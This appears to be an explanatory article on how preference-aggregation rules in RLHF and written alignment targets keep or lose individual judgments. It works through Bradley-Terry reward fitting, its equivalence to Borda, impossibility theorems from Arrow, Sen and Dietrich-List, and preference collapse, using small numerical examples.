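# How preference-aggregation rules affect whether a collective AI alignment target preserves individual judgments

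## From many people's judgments to one target for a model

A preference-aggregation rule combines many people's judgments into one collective judgment, which may be a winner, a ranking, or a set of probabilities over the options. Elections use such rules, and social choice theory is the study of them. Training language models also depends on them, because developers ask people which of a model's answers they prefer, and people disagree, but the developers need a single objective to train the model towards. This objective, called the alignment target, may be a scoring function, a distribution over answers, or a written set of principles. The aggregation rule determines how much of any one person's judgment the target preserves.

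### Where the disagreement goes

The best-known way to turn many people's judgments into one target is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. The model then generates several answers to each prompt, people rank or compare them, and developers use these judgments to fit a reward model, which scores each answer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In production, developers repeat this loop many times with new comparisons.

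*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) adds a vote to that outline. When more than one annotator (a person who rates or compares answers for training) has judged the same answers, somebody has to combine the judgments before they reach the reward model. Suppose ten annotators compare two answers and seven prefer the first. Developers can record "the first is better", or they can record 70%. The plain label removes the other three annotators' judgments from the data before training starts.

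If nobody combines the labels, the fitting of the reward model does it anyway. Most developers fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that answer a beats answer b depends only on the gap between their scores r(a) and r(b):

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

A 70% preference for one answer over another corresponds to a gap of about 0.85 between their scores. Each answer gets one score, which doesn't record who preferred what. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, conclude that when annotators really disagree, reward fitting becomes preference aggregation as well as statistical estimation. Under idealised conditions, it ranks answers as the Borda rule (defined below) would. It is disputed whether the disagreement is error that should average out or something worth keeping.

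More of the individual judgments can be lost in the last stage, when a language model is trained to maximise the reward. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, work through a near-tie between two answers. Suppose that 501 of a thousand people prefer the first answer and 499 the second. The reward model scores the first answer very slightly higher, and a language model that only maximises reward then gives that answer every time. If two of the 501 change their minds, it gives the second answer every time. The usual penalty for drifting from the pretrained model softens this jump, which helps the 499, but it works by pulling the model back towards its pretrained habits, not by counting their preferences. Those habits come with no guarantee of alignment, as Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*.

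Developers can choose the stage at which they combine people's judgments. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes three approaches. The classical pipeline pools everyone's raw comparisons and fits one model to them. "Virtual democracy" fits a separate model of each person and has those models vote on every new case. The third approach also fits a model of each person, but then merges the models into one. Each approach uses more information about individuals than the one before it.

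A written target does not avoid the problem, because somebody has to decide what goes into it. For example, Anthropic says the post-training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aims at behaviour that matches the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask how to combine people's views when they differ over the principles.

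### The main rules

A dictatorship always returns the judgment of one person, chosen in advance, whatever everybody else thinks. What Coyne calls the extension model of annotation comes close to this, with the designers in effect acting as the dictator. On this model, annotators exist to reproduce the designers' own judgments in cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule them freely.

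A random dictatorship picks one person by lottery and follows that person's preferences. Kim and colleagues define this for a language model as giving each answer with a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first. The developer can use one draw for the whole model or a new draw for each question. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) find that the expected effect on people's welfare is the same either way, given their assumptions about how preferences work. Other rules use lotteries differently. Maximal lotteries, for example, pick a distribution over answers that no other distribution beats on average in majority comparisons.

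Plurality counts only each person's first choice, and the answer with the most votes wins. Majority rule compares answers in pairs, and the answer that more people prefer wins each pair. An answer that beats every other answer is the Condorcet winner. The Copeland rule ranks answers by how many others they beat.

The Borda rule also compares answers in pairs but, unlike majority rule, it takes into account how many people prefer each answer. An answer gets one point each time a person prefers it to another answer. With three answers, each person therefore gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. Beating a rival by five votes to none adds five points to an answer's score, compared with three points for a win by three to two.

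Averaging needs richer input than rankings. It represents each person's judgment as a set of numbers, such as the weights they give to different features of an answer, and takes the mean, counting each group in proportion to its size. Baharav and colleagues report that the few works that merge individual models directly use this rule by default.

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, calls the choice among such methods a value judgment, because the same votes can produce different winners. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues with 23 voters, each of three options wins under a different rule. Four voters rank them A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. Borda elects C, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes its votes on, elects A. In head-to-head majority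 votes, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so no option beats both others and there is no Condorcet winner. The ranked pairs method resolves this cycle by dropping the narrowest majority, A's over B, and elects B.

### Five measures of what survives

To say that one of these rules preserves people's judgments better than another, one needs a measure, and the literature offers several.

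Unanimity is the least demanding requirement. If every person prefers one answer to another, the collective must rank them that way too. Economists call this Pareto optimality, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) defines it for rankings of model answers. Halpern and colleagues do not expect perfect agreement to be common in practice, but they care about the requirement because a rule that breaks it ignores the strongest possible signal of consensus. Wojtowicz and colleagues use "unanimity" for a weaker requirement that applies only when people have identical preferences about everything. Here the term refers to the pairwise version.

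The same idea can be extended from unanimous preferences to majority preferences. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* calls a ranking consistent with pairwise majorities if it places one answer above another exactly when most people do. No such ranking exists for the 23 voters above because their majority preferences form a cycle, so the requirement can apply only when there is no cycle. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) takes for granted that a collective ranking should respect both unanimous and majority preferences. This is hard to dispute for unanimous preferences but much less obvious for majority preferences, as the example in the next part shows.

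Individual proportionality gives minorities a claim of their own. Baharav and colleagues define it by counting pairs. If people of one type make up a share α of the population, the collective ranking should order at least a fraction α of all pairs the way they would:

(pairs on which the collective agrees with the type) / (all pairs) ≥ α

So if a type makes up 40% of the people, the ranking should agree with it on at least 40% of pairs. The requirement can apply to each batch of decisions or, less strictly, to the average over many batches. This is a weak guarantee for small groups. A random ranking agrees with anyone on half the pairs on average, so a 40% minority that gets only 40% of pairs does worse than it would under a random ranking.

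Distribution matching compares how often a model gives each answer with how often people do. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. If 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want to keep things as they are, the model should give those answers in those proportions. The result depends on whose proportions one checks. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other favour option A. A model that swaps the two groups' views still matches the overall fifty-fifty split exactly, but it is far off for each group.

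Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, distinguish distribution matching from the requirement that a model always give the Condorcet winner when there is one. The distinction matters because, if 60% of people prefer the first of two answers, a model that matches the distribution gives that answer 60% of the time, while a model that meets the Condorcet requirement always gives it.

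A welfare floor is based on how much people benefit rather than on how they rank the options. The designer sets a minimum benefit for each person or group, then picks the target with the highest total benefit among those that meet every minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues list several possible floors. The floor could ensure that nobody ends up worse off than under a model that chooses at random, or that nobody loses more than a fixed fraction of the most they could have gained. It could also be the highest level that everyone can reach at once. All of these require information about how much people care, which a plain comparison does not provide.

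### Five people and three colours

A small example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues is enough to compare the rules and the measures. Five people rank three colours. Two rank red over green over blue, and the other three rank blue over red over green.

Majority voting ranks the options blue, red, green. Blue beats both red and green by three to two, and red beats green by five to zero. Blue is therefore the Condorcet winner, and also the plurality winner. Borda ranks them red, blue, green. Red scores 7 points (five against green and two against blue), blue scores 6 (three against each rival), and green scores 2. Red wins because nobody ranks it last. A random dictatorship picks blue 60% of the time, red 40% of the time and green never.

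Maura-Rivero and colleagues find the Borda result counterintuitive, since a majority has blue as its favourite. Counting each person's agreement over the three pairs (red–green, red–blue and green–blue) makes it look rather better:

| Collective ranking | Rule that returns it | Agreement with the three people (60%) | Agreement with the two people (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, red, green | Majority | 3/3 | 1/3 |
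| Red, blue, green | Borda | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red, green, blue | Dictator from the minority | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| One person's ranking, by lottery | Random dictatorship | 11/15 on average | 9/15 on average |

The majority ranking agrees with the three people on every pair but with the other two on only a third of the pairs, below their 40% share. It fails individual proportionality because it follows the majority on every pair. If a member of the minority is the dictator, the ranking agrees with the two on every pair and with the three on a third, which is much further below their 60% share. The Borda ranking agrees with everyone on two thirds of the pairs, above both shares. Random dictatorship also exceeds both shares, but only on average, since any single draw leaves one group with a third.

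Unanimity doesn't distinguish between these rules. The only judgment all five people share is that red is better than green, and every ranking in the table, including the dictator's, puts red above green.

The table omits averaging because its result depends on the scores people give, not just on their rankings. If each person gives two points to a favourite, one to a second choice and none to the last, the mean scores reproduce the Borda ranking. If the three people who favour blue instead give it ten points, with one for red and none for green, the mean ranks blue first, then red, then green, as the majority does. If those three keep their original scores and the other two give red ten, green nine and blue none, the mean ranks red first, then green, then blue, as the minority does. Each person's order of preference is the same in all three cases. Averaging responds to how strongly people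 feel, which may be desirable, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate.

The results change again under the other two measures. Suppose three models answer the question "which colour is best?" One always says blue, the majority's choice. Another always says red, the Borda winner. The third follows the random dictatorship, and only it matches the distribution of first choices. By this standard, the model that always says blue gives the wrong colour 40% of the time, and the model that always says red does so 60% of the time. Borda therefore does worst on this measure, although it treated the two groups most evenly on pairs.

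If the two-one-nothing points measure real benefits, a welfare floor could require that nobody do worse than under a model that names a colour at random, which would give each person one point on average. Always saying red meets this floor, since the two people get two points each and the three get one each. Always saying blue fails because the two people get nothing. The random dictatorship falls just short, giving the two people 0.8 points each on average. These results depend on the three people liking red half as much as blue. If red is worth only 0.1 to them, a random colour gives them 0.7 on average, so always saying red also falls below the floor.

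"Preserves individual judgments" therefore has no single meaning, even for five people with fully known preferences and only three colours to choose from. One person can argue that majority voting respects people's judgments because all three pairs go the way most people want, while another can argue that it overrides them by counting only the pairs that went the way the two people who lost wanted.

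## Theorems on what no aggregation rule can preserve

Majority rule has a strong claim to be the right way to combine people's judgments on a single pair of answers. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that accepts any pattern of votes, gives every voter equal weight, treats the two options alike, and makes an option that was winning or tied win if it gains votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* counts this among the formal arguments for majority rule. Annotators usually compare two answers at a time, so May's theorem applies to each comparison, but it doesn't cover how the comparisons fit together in one target.

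Suppose three equal groups rank three answers like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A | B | C |
| One third | B | C | A |
| One third | C | A | B |

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. For example, two thirds of people may prefer answer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Condorcet discovered such cycles in 1785, and the 23 voters described earlier are a less symmetrical case. Whichever of the three answers a developer trains the model to give, two thirds of the people would prefer one particular alternative.

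A reward model cannot reproduce a cycle, because it gives each answer a single score and scores always fall into an order. If the three groups supply equal numbers of comparisons on every pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are all equal, so the model treats each pair as a tie even though two thirds of the comparisons favor one answer.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some other rule could do better. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and worked out which rules meet all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the now standard version, for rules that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking.

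Unrestricted domain requires the rule to work for every combination of rankings that people could have. Social ordering requires the result to be a ranking, which may have ties but not cycles. Majority voting fails this condition because it can produce cycles. Weak Pareto is another name for unanimity, and non-dictatorship excludes any rule under which one fixed person always prevails. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the collective order of two options to depend only on how people rank those two against each other.

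Arrow proved that with three or more options no rule meets all five conditions. A dictatorship meets every condition except the one that rules it out. It works for any combination of rankings because it uses only the dictator's. Its result is an ordering because the dictator's ranking is one. If everyone prefers A to B, the dictator does too, so the collective ranking puts A above B. The collective order of A and B depends only on how the dictator ranks those two.

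To see why every other rule fails, call a group decisive if the collective follows it whenever all its members agree on a pair, however everyone else ranks that pair. Unanimity makes the whole population decisive. Now split any decisive group into two parts, G and H. Suppose, as in the earlier cycle, that G ranks the options A, B, C, H ranks them C, A, B, and everyone else ranks them B, C, A. G and H both prefer A to B, so the collective must as well. If the collective ranks C below A, then G has prevailed alone, since only G prefers A to C. If it ranks C level with A or above it, then C is also above B, and H has prevailed alone, since only H prefers C to B. By independence, the part that prevailed will do so on that pair whenever opinion divides in the same way, and a further short argument from unanimity and transitivity shows that it is decisive on every pair. So any decisive group of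 two or more people contains a smaller decisive group, and repeated splitting leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

The proof relies heavily on independence, a condition that most practical rules break. The Borda rule breaks it in the example of the five people and three colours, where red beat blue by seven points to six. If the three people who favour blue move red from second place to last, behind green, red drops to four points and blue wins with six. The collective order of red and blue reverses even though nobody has changed their ranking of one against the other.

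### Private choices

In work that brought these theorems to RLHF, Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, treats annotators as voters who rank a model's outputs. In Mishra's example, 30% of them rank three outputs X, Y, Z, another 45% rank them Y, Z, X, and the remaining 25% rank them Z, X, Y. Plurality picks Y, with 45% of first places. Pairwise majorities pick nothing, because 55% prefer X to Y, 75% prefer Y to Z and 70% prefer Z to X. (Mishra's text has plurality choosing X and majority rule choosing Y, but the percentages don't support this.)

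Mishra concludes that two companies with the same annotators could end up with differently aligned models, and that developers should therefore publish their voting rules, for example in a model's documentation. The advice is sensible, though it rests on the fact that different rules can give different results from the same votes, not on Arrow's theorem. Arrow showed that no rule meets all of his conditions, but companies could still all use the same rule.

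Mishra also discusses a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970. Some choices seem to be one person's own business. In Sen's example, if you want your walls to be pink, they should be pink, even if most of your neighbours would like them white. His condition of minimal liberalism requires only that at least two people each have one pair of options that their own preference decides. Sen proved that no rule can meet this condition and also respect unanimity for every possible combination of preferences.

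Sen's original example concerned who should read a racy novel. The same pattern fits an assistant shared by two colleagues, Ann and Ben, which can make crude jokes with Ann only, with Ben only, or with neither. Ann dislikes the jokes, but she would sooner put up with them than let Ben enjoy them, so she ranks the options neither, Ann only, Ben only. Ben enjoys the jokes, and enjoys even more the thought of Ann having to hear them, so he ranks them Ann only, Ben only, neither. The choice between "Ann only" and "neither" affects only what Ann hears, so her preference should settle it, which eliminates "Ann only". By the same reasoning Ben's preference eliminates "neither". Both of them prefer "Ann only" to "Ben only", so unanimity eliminates "Ben only", and no option is left. (Mishra's own illustration, about statements calling a political party fascist, doesn't produce a contradiction with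 the rankings printed there.)

Mishra infers that a model trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, and recommends models aligned narrowly with particular groups. The inference goes further than the theorem, which guarantees only that some combination of preferences makes the rule fail, not that real users have those preferences. The recommendation also has a drawback. If Ann and Ben in the example each set their own assistant, the result is "Ben only", which both of them like less than "Ann only". Personal settings protect private choices by ignoring what people want for each other, even when they agree. Here that seems a small loss, since Ann and Ben agree only because each wants to interfere with the other's choice.

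### Majorities that contradict themselves

A written set of principles raises a similar difficulty, because the principles bear on one another. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) give an example in which three experts consider three propositions about the year 2050. The propositions are that greenhouse gas concentrations will exceed a certain level (p), that the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free (q), and that if p is true, then q is true.

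| Proposition | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| If p, then q | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| q | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Each expert is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts that p implies q, and rejects q. The same could happen to three people drafting rules for a model. Let p be "instructions for picking locks are dangerous" and q be "the model must refuse to give them". If the drafters vote clause by clause, they could produce a document in which the instructions are dangerous, the model must refuse to give them if they are dangerous, and the model need not refuse.

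Philip Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma. It comes from legal scholarship by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who described a court that can reach opposite verdicts depending on whether its judges vote on the grounds for liability or on liability itself. The cycle is a similar problem, because a ranking is a set of judgments of the form "A is better than B" linked by transitivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that for sufficiently connected sets of yes-or-no propositions, the only rules that accept every consistent input, return a complete and consistent output, decide each proposition only from the judgments on it, and preserve unanimous judgments are dictatorships. Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties follows as a special case.

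Requiring consistency here means preserving fewer individual judgments. The contradictory majority view matches each expert on two of the three propositions, or six of the nine judgments. No consistent set of answers matches more than five. Only the experts' own sets match five, and choosing one of them preserves all three of that expert's judgments but only one from each of the others.

### Dietrich and List's impossibility theorem

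The 2026 paper extends the problem from yes-or-no questions to questions with many possible values, such as grades, probabilities or quantities. Three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which must equal the product of the other two. Their median estimates are €106,000, 26 million workers and €2,900 billion, but the first two figures multiply to €2,756 billion. The averages are also inconsistent, since €103,000 and 30 million workers imply €3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is about €3,016 billion.

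Dietrich and List set six conditions for a rule that combines complete sets of judgments:

- Universality: the rule accepts every combination of consistent individual judgments.
- Collective rationality: the collective judgments are always consistent with each other.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who submitted which judgments.
- Pairwise neutrality: suppose the group splits between two sets of judgments, and the set that subgroup C supports wins. If C and the rest swap sets, C's side must still win.
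- Issuewise independence: the collective judgment on each question depends only on people's judgments on that question.
- Reinforcement monotonicity: if one more person comes round to the collective judgments, the collective judgments stay as they are.

A problem is non-simple if some combination of judgments on three or more questions is inconsistent but becomes consistent when any one judgment is removed. The experts' majority view is such a combination, since any two of its three judgments are consistent with each other. By Theorem 1, no rule meets all six conditions for a non-simple problem. The theorem applies whenever one quantity depends on two or more others, and it would apply to nearly any document that contains a general rule, a description of a case, and a verdict on that case.

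The familiar rules fail in different places.

| Rule | Always consistent? | Decides each question separately? | Other condition it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median on each question | No | Yes | None |
| Average on each question | No | Yes | Reinforcement monotonicity |
| Plurality on each question | No | Yes | None |
| Fixed positions other than the median, such as the lowest value | No | Yes | Pairwise neutrality |
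| Global plurality | Yes | No | None |
| Distance-based rules | Yes | No | None |
| Dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Anonymity |

Only three kinds of rule in the table are reliably consistent, because they choose a complete set of judgments instead of deciding each judgment separately. A dictatorship returns one person's set, which is consistent because that person is. Global plurality returns the set submitted by the most people. A distance-based rule picks the consistent set closest overall to what people submitted.

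Global plurality can contradict the majority on every question. Suppose seven people answer four unrelated yes-or-no questions. Two say no to everything, one says yes to everything, and each of the other four says no to a different single question and yes to the rest. On each question, four of the seven say yes. But the only complete set of answers that two people share is four noes, so global plurality returns it. As the number of questions grows, fewer people will agree on all of them, and the winning set may represent very few people.

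Distance-based rules make better use of what people submit. The usual measure, the Hamming distance, counts the questions on which two sets of answers differ. The rule combines each consistent set's distances from everyone's answers into a single figure and chooses the set with the lowest. If it adds the distances, it returns the question-by-question majority whenever that majority is consistent, a requirement that Pigozzi (2025), in *Notes to Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, calls majority preservation. With the three climate experts, each expert's own set has a total distance of four, so the rule returns a three-way tie, and breaking the tie means following one expert.

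How the rule combines the distances also affects whose judgments are overridden. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two friends want to buy someone a book and take her out to dinner, and a third wants neither. Minimising the sum of the distances selects both presents, which overrides the third friend on both questions. Minimising the largest distance selects either the book or the dinner, but not both, so each friend gets their way on one of the two questions.

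### Why people might misreport their judgments

Dietrich and List call issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity more contestable than the other four conditions, but defend them on grounds of honesty. A rule is manipulable if someone who disagrees with the collective judgment on a question can move it towards their own by misreporting something. Averaging is manipulable because exaggerating an estimate moves the average. The median is not, because exaggerating an estimate that is already above the median leaves the median unchanged.

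By Theorem 2, any non-manipulable rule that accepts all consistent inputs must satisfy both contested conditions, reinforcement monotonicity and independence. Without reinforcement monotonicity, somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting on the question they care about. Without independence, they can gain by misreporting on a different question. For example, suppose the GDP panel avoids inconsistency by multiplying the median productivity by the median employment, which gives a GDP of €2,756 billion. The first expert honestly estimates GDP at €2,900 billion and employment at 25 million. By reporting about 27.4 million workers instead, this expert raises the median employment to that figure and obtains a collective GDP of about €2,900 billion, although the collective employment figure is then further from the expert's real view.

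Theorem 3 combines the two results. For a non-simple problem, no non-manipulable rule satisfies universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality. It resembles the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. That theorem covers rules that pick one winner from rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, such a rule is either dictatorial or open to manipulation. For example, the five people choosing a colour by the Borda rule can manipulate the result. If two of the three who favour blue pretend to prefer green to red, blue beats red by six points to five.

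People with an opportunity to manipulate may have no reason to take it, since, as Dietrich and List point out, they may not know how others will judge and may care about telling the truth. Under their definition, a person also has an opportunity to manipulate if they gain on one question but lose on another, as the GDP expert does.

### How far the theorems bind an alignment target

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) argues that these conditions, which were written for elections, need translating before anyone applies them to reward models. In an election, a fixed set of voters ranks every candidate on a fixed list to choose a winner. In RLHF, the annotators are a sample of a larger population, and they see only a few of the endless possible prompts and answers. Each annotator judges a small part of that sample, and the reward model then has to score answers that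 nobody has judged. The paper's version of unanimity, for example, covers unseen answers and unseen people, and counts only preferences stronger than a set margin.

Arrow's theorem still applies despite these differences. Scores imply a ranking, and the conditions apply to that ranking. The theorem also applies when annotators supply only some of the comparisons, because any fixed method that works from part of people's rankings could also be used on complete ones, where Arrow showed that no method succeeds. The theorem shows that every rule fails for some combination of preferences, but not how often such combinations occur. Political scientists have found majority cycles fairly rare in elections, but whether they are rare among judgments of model answers depends on the people and the prompts.

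Dai and Fleisig consider misreporting a less pressing concern for reward models, because there are so many possible answers and the output is a scoring function instead of a winner. A paid annotator who judges a few hundred pairs would struggle to steer a model towards a particular opinion. The argument is weaker for a public consultation on a short list of principles, where participants can see the options, guess how others will vote and organise.

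Dietrich and List's theorem also matters most when the target is a written document. A reward model's scores for answers to different prompts can reflect contradictory principles without anyone noticing, but a contradictory document leaves the model, or whoever trains it, to decide which clause to follow. That choice, which nobody voted on, is itself a way of aggregating judgments.

### What each way out costs

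Most social choice theorists now read Arrow's theorem as a list of conditions to trade off against each other, rather than as a proof that collective choice is hopeless.

The most common compromise is to stop deciding each pair or question separately. Conitzer and colleagues take the general lesson for rankings to be that a rule must weaken independence if it is to avoid dictators, oligarchs and people with vetoes. The political theorist Gerry Mackie gives a good argument that this is no great loss, using the American presidential election of 2000. Voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln obviously should not have affected the order of Bush and Gore, but independence also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Still, once independence is weakened, a model's ranking of two answers depends on which other answers the developer happened to include. Judgments on linked questions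 raise a similar problem, since somebody has to decide which questions come first. If the lock-picking drafters vote on the danger and on the conditional rule and derive the verdict from those votes, the model refuses, although two of the three drafters think it shouldn't.

Another approach is to assume that people disagree only in certain ways. Suppose the possible answers to a question run from most cautious to most permissive, and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of people, majority voting then always produces a ranking, with the median person's favourite on top. Everyone else affects the top choice only by which side of the median they are on. The assumption also excludes people who want the model either to answer fully or to refuse, and who like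 a half-answer least. Dietrich and List describe a comparable restriction for linked questions, under which any two people differ in the same direction on every question. The median judgments are then always consistent, because they match the complete judgments of one person in the middle. Discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to such a pattern, but it does this by changing their judgments before they are aggregated.

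Information about how strongly people feel also offers a way to avoid Arrow's impossibility. Sen proved that measuring each person's strength of preference is not enough unless the measurements can be compared between people. Otherwise, nobody can say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another's. Grades such as "good", "acceptable" and "terrible" are a more modest option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that ranking options by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, once these are restated for grades. This works only if people mean the same thing by each grade. If their standards may differ widely, an impossibility much like Arrow's applies. The median can also ignore strong objections. If 51 people out of 101 grade an answer as good and 50 as terrible, it ranks above an answer that all 101 find acceptable. Adding up benefits, which Harsanyi's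 theorem supports, would count the 50 people's objections, but it rewards exaggeration.

A rule can also leave some questions undecided. If three judgments contradict each other, everyone who is consistent rejects at least one of them, so at least a third of the people reject the least popular of the three. A group that adopts only judgments with more than two thirds' support will therefore never adopt all three. But it will take no position on any question with a narrower majority, which in the lock-picking example means all of them. Arrow's ordering condition can be relaxed in a similar way, by no longer requiring ties to be transitive. Gibbard found that if all the other conditions stay, every rule this allows has an oligarchy, a group that gets its way when its members agree, and in which each member can block the collective from preferring the opposite of what that member prefers.

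Finally, the target can be a set of probabilities instead of a ranking. Conitzer and colleagues note that language models already respond at random, and that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair. They also suggest rules that pick several answers for the model to present together. A random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person drawn at random, avoids the conflict between honesty and equal treatment because nobody gains by misreporting and everyone has the same chance of being drawn. But any one user may receive a view that most people reject.

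Linked questions also restrict how the model can draw its answers. It is always consistent if it draws a complete set of judgments from one of the three drafters. If it instead draws each answer separately, in the same proportions as the drafters' answers, it matches their views on every question, but its answers contradict each other in 13 cases out of 27.

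## Proofs about the rules hidden in standard preference training

Whenever developers fit a reward model to comparisons of answers, they use a voting rule, though they seldom state it. The rule depends on details that look purely technical, such as how many people label each pair.

### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda rule

Developers find the Bradley-Terry scores by minimising a loss. Whenever an annotator prefers answer w to answer l, the comparison adds

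log(1 + e^(−(r(w) − r(l))))

to the total. With equal scores this comes to 0.69. If w scores two points above l it comes to 0.13, and if w scores two points below l it comes to 2.13, so confident mistakes cost the most.

To see what this does when people disagree, Halpern and colleagues consider a single prompt. They assume that the developers know what share of the population prefers each answer to each of the others, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. The best-fitting scores then rank the answers in the same order as their Borda scores. Here, an answer's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to an alternative drawn at random from the sampled answers.

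The proof is short. Write P(y beats z) for the share of people who prefer y to z, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) for the share that the model predicts from a score gap of t. If the developers raise the score of one answer y slightly, the loss changes at a rate proportional to the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z) over the alternatives z. At the minimum that rate must be zero for every answer, so

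average of P(y beats z) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is y's Borda score. The right side is an increasing function of r(y), and the function is the same for every answer because every answer is compared with the same pool of alternatives. So one answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

Ernst Zermelo published this equation in 1929 in a paper on scoring tournaments, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the Borda result for RLHF in 2024.

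In the example with five people and three colours, three people rank blue over red over green, and two rank red over green over blue. Only differences between scores matter, so green's can be set to 0. The best fit then gives red about 1.55 and blue about 1.24, which places red above blue even though three of the five people prefer blue.

| Pair | People who prefer the first colour | Share the fitted model predicts |
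|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red or green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue or green | 60% | 78% |

The model gets all three pairs wrong, and it predicts that red beats blue when most people prefer blue. No set of three scores could do much better, because a single scale cannot produce these three shares at once. The fit does get the totals right. Red's two shares add up to 140% in both columns, and blue's add up to 120%.

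Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. Whether that is desirable depends on the question. On a contested political topic, a developer may want an answer that no group strongly objects to. The classic complaint is that the rule also favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

### The answers that happen to be in the pool

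A Borda score is an average over alternatives, so it depends on which alternatives the developers sampled. Against a red or a blue alternative, blue scores 10 points higher than red (counting a colour against itself as a tie). Against a green alternative, red scores 40 points higher than blue. Red's average is therefore higher only if green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled alternatives. If green is rarer than that, the same five people's opinions produce a reward model that ranks blue first.

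In RLHF the pool usually comes from the language model itself, so the model's habits help settle disagreements between people. A model asked the same question many times will often give one answer in several wordings. Suppose the pool holds four phrasings of "red", one "blue" and one "green", and that people are evenly split among the phrasings. Green is now a sixth of the pool, and the extra copies of red cause it to lose first place to blue, with a Borda score of 0.57 against 0.58.

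Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proved in 2025 that standard Bradley-Terry training has this weakness in general, and they proposed a repair, which Halpern and colleagues describe. They call a method robust if adding a near-copy of an answer gives the copy almost the same score as the original and barely changes the other scores. The repair weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other sampled answer. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights, and a small penalty keeps the scores from growing too large. The weighted method is robust if people's preferences change smoothly from one answer to a similar one.

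In the example, the four phrasings of "red" would share one portion of weight. If the three colours occupy equally large regions of the space, each again gets a third of the pool and red leads again. But somebody has to choose the space and the measure of distance. A measure that places green close to blue could shrink green's region to less than a fifth of the space, and then blue wins. The repair stops the result from depending on how many phrasings of an answer happen to be sampled, but the designer must still decide which answers count as the same, which seems the better thing to argue about.

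### Preference collapse

The scores do not yet say how often the trained model gives each answer. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for a language model that training has fully optimised, with the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point:

new probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × e^(β·r(y))

The number β, the tilt, is the inverse of the penalty's weight. A weak penalty means a strong tilt. If the model starts out naming the three colours equally often, the fitted scores lead to these results:

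| Tilt | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% | almost never |

Three of the five people prefer blue, but at a tilt of 10 the trained model answers blue one time in twenty. The score gap between red and blue is only 0.3 at every tilt. Training multiplies this gap by the tilt and then exponentiates it, so a small lead for red in the reward model makes the trained model answer red almost every time. Researchers call this preference collapse.

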